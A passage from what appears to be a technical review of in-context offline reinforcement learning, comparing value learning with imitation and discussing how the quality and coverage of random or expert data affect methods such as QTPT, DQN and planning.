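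The results on D4RL are hard to interpret. On the smallest AntMaze task, Lin and colleagues report success rates of 35.9% for QTPT and 27.0% for imitation, but they averaged only the checkpoints at which a model had some success. A model that succeeded 40% of the time at one checkpoint and never at nine others would therefore score 40%, not 4%. The two Kitchen results have the same problem, and the differences there are small compared with the variation between runs.

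Value learning can also be sensitive to details of the network. In the original bandit tests, replacing QTPT's attention mechanism with the standard softmax version raised the reward lost on random data from 30.9 to 197.3, close to the loss from random play. Moeini and colleagues report that training long-context networks on rewards is often unstable.

Lin and colleagues found another limit when they trained a small language model on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, treating each token as an action. When the model chose tokens by predicted value alone, it often repeated itself. They suggest that value learning distorts the model's language. Overvaluation may also contribute, because almost every possible token is missing from the data at any given point. Using the values to adjust an imitation policy raised average accuracy by 1.81% over imitation alone.

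### What random data can teach

Dong and colleagues considered it very unlikely that their Decision Importance Transformer could find near-optimal actions from purely random trajectories. Their view is consistent with QTPT's results because the two methods use the data differently. The Decision Importance Transformer still imitates recorded actions, and random actions are poor examples to imitate. QTPT needs only to learn what each action leads to, and random trajectories can provide that information.

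Action quality and action coverage are therefore separate properties of a dataset. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, DQN scored higher with the learners' early behaviour than with their final behaviour, 0.39 against 0.34, while imitation scored 0.18 and 0.42. Poor but varied data were better for plain value learning, and skilled but narrow data were better for imitation. (Unsuccessful episodes are longer, so the early datasets also contained more steps.)

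Random data have a further advantage when a skilled demonstrator knows something that the recordings leave out. In Ortega and colleagues' five-armed bandit, the expert knows which arm is best and usually pulls it, so every arm wins in 55% of its recorded pulls, while an arm picked at random wins only 35% of the time. Value learning from the expert's recordings would also overestimate how often an arm wins, because the expert's choice of an arm is evidence that the arm is good. Random data avoid this error because the choice of arm doesn't depend on which arm is best.

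Coverage requires the data to contain good actions in the states where a good policy would need them, not just every action somewhere. Random pulls provide this immediately in a bandit. But if an agent must make ten correct choices in a row, with five options each time, random behaviour reaches the end about once in 10 million attempts, so the data covers the early choices well but contains almost no examples of the later ones.

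The left-biased robot is an intermediate case. It tries every move, and value learning would not favour "left" merely because it is common. But in the 9 by 9 room, the robot gets three columns to the right in fewer than one episode in 4,000. A thousand episodes with a goal that far to the right would probably contain no reward to learn from, so the model would have to generalise from other goals. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Tarasov and colleagues tested a behaviour policy with such a strong preference for one wrong move.

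The method in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* fills gaps in coverage through new interaction, but its estimated returns can rank actions wrongly if a random policy chooses the later actions. Suppose one move leads to a certain reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 10 after three correct choices from five options each. A random policy earns 0.08 on average after the second move, so the first has the higher estimated return. Backups that take the maximum over next actions would rank the moves correctly, provided the data include the successful sequence or its parts.

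### Planning and mixed objectives

Son and colleagues' planning method uses predicted rewards differently, to search a tree of possible action sequences. A model used this way can learn about the environment from random data for the same reason that a model can learn action values from such data.

Chen and colleagues, in their work on filtering learning histories, say this planning method is especially helpful when the source algorithm is poor. Son and colleagues' robot-arm results give little support for that, since planning helped the hierarchical model less with the poor SAC histories than with the good PPO ones.

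*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) combines value learning with imitation. Its transformer takes a compact description of the task as input and has separate outputs for the policy and the values. The policy output learns to favour high-valued actions within a constraint set by the dataset. As with CQL, that constraint protects against overvalued actions but keeps some of the behaviour policy's influence.
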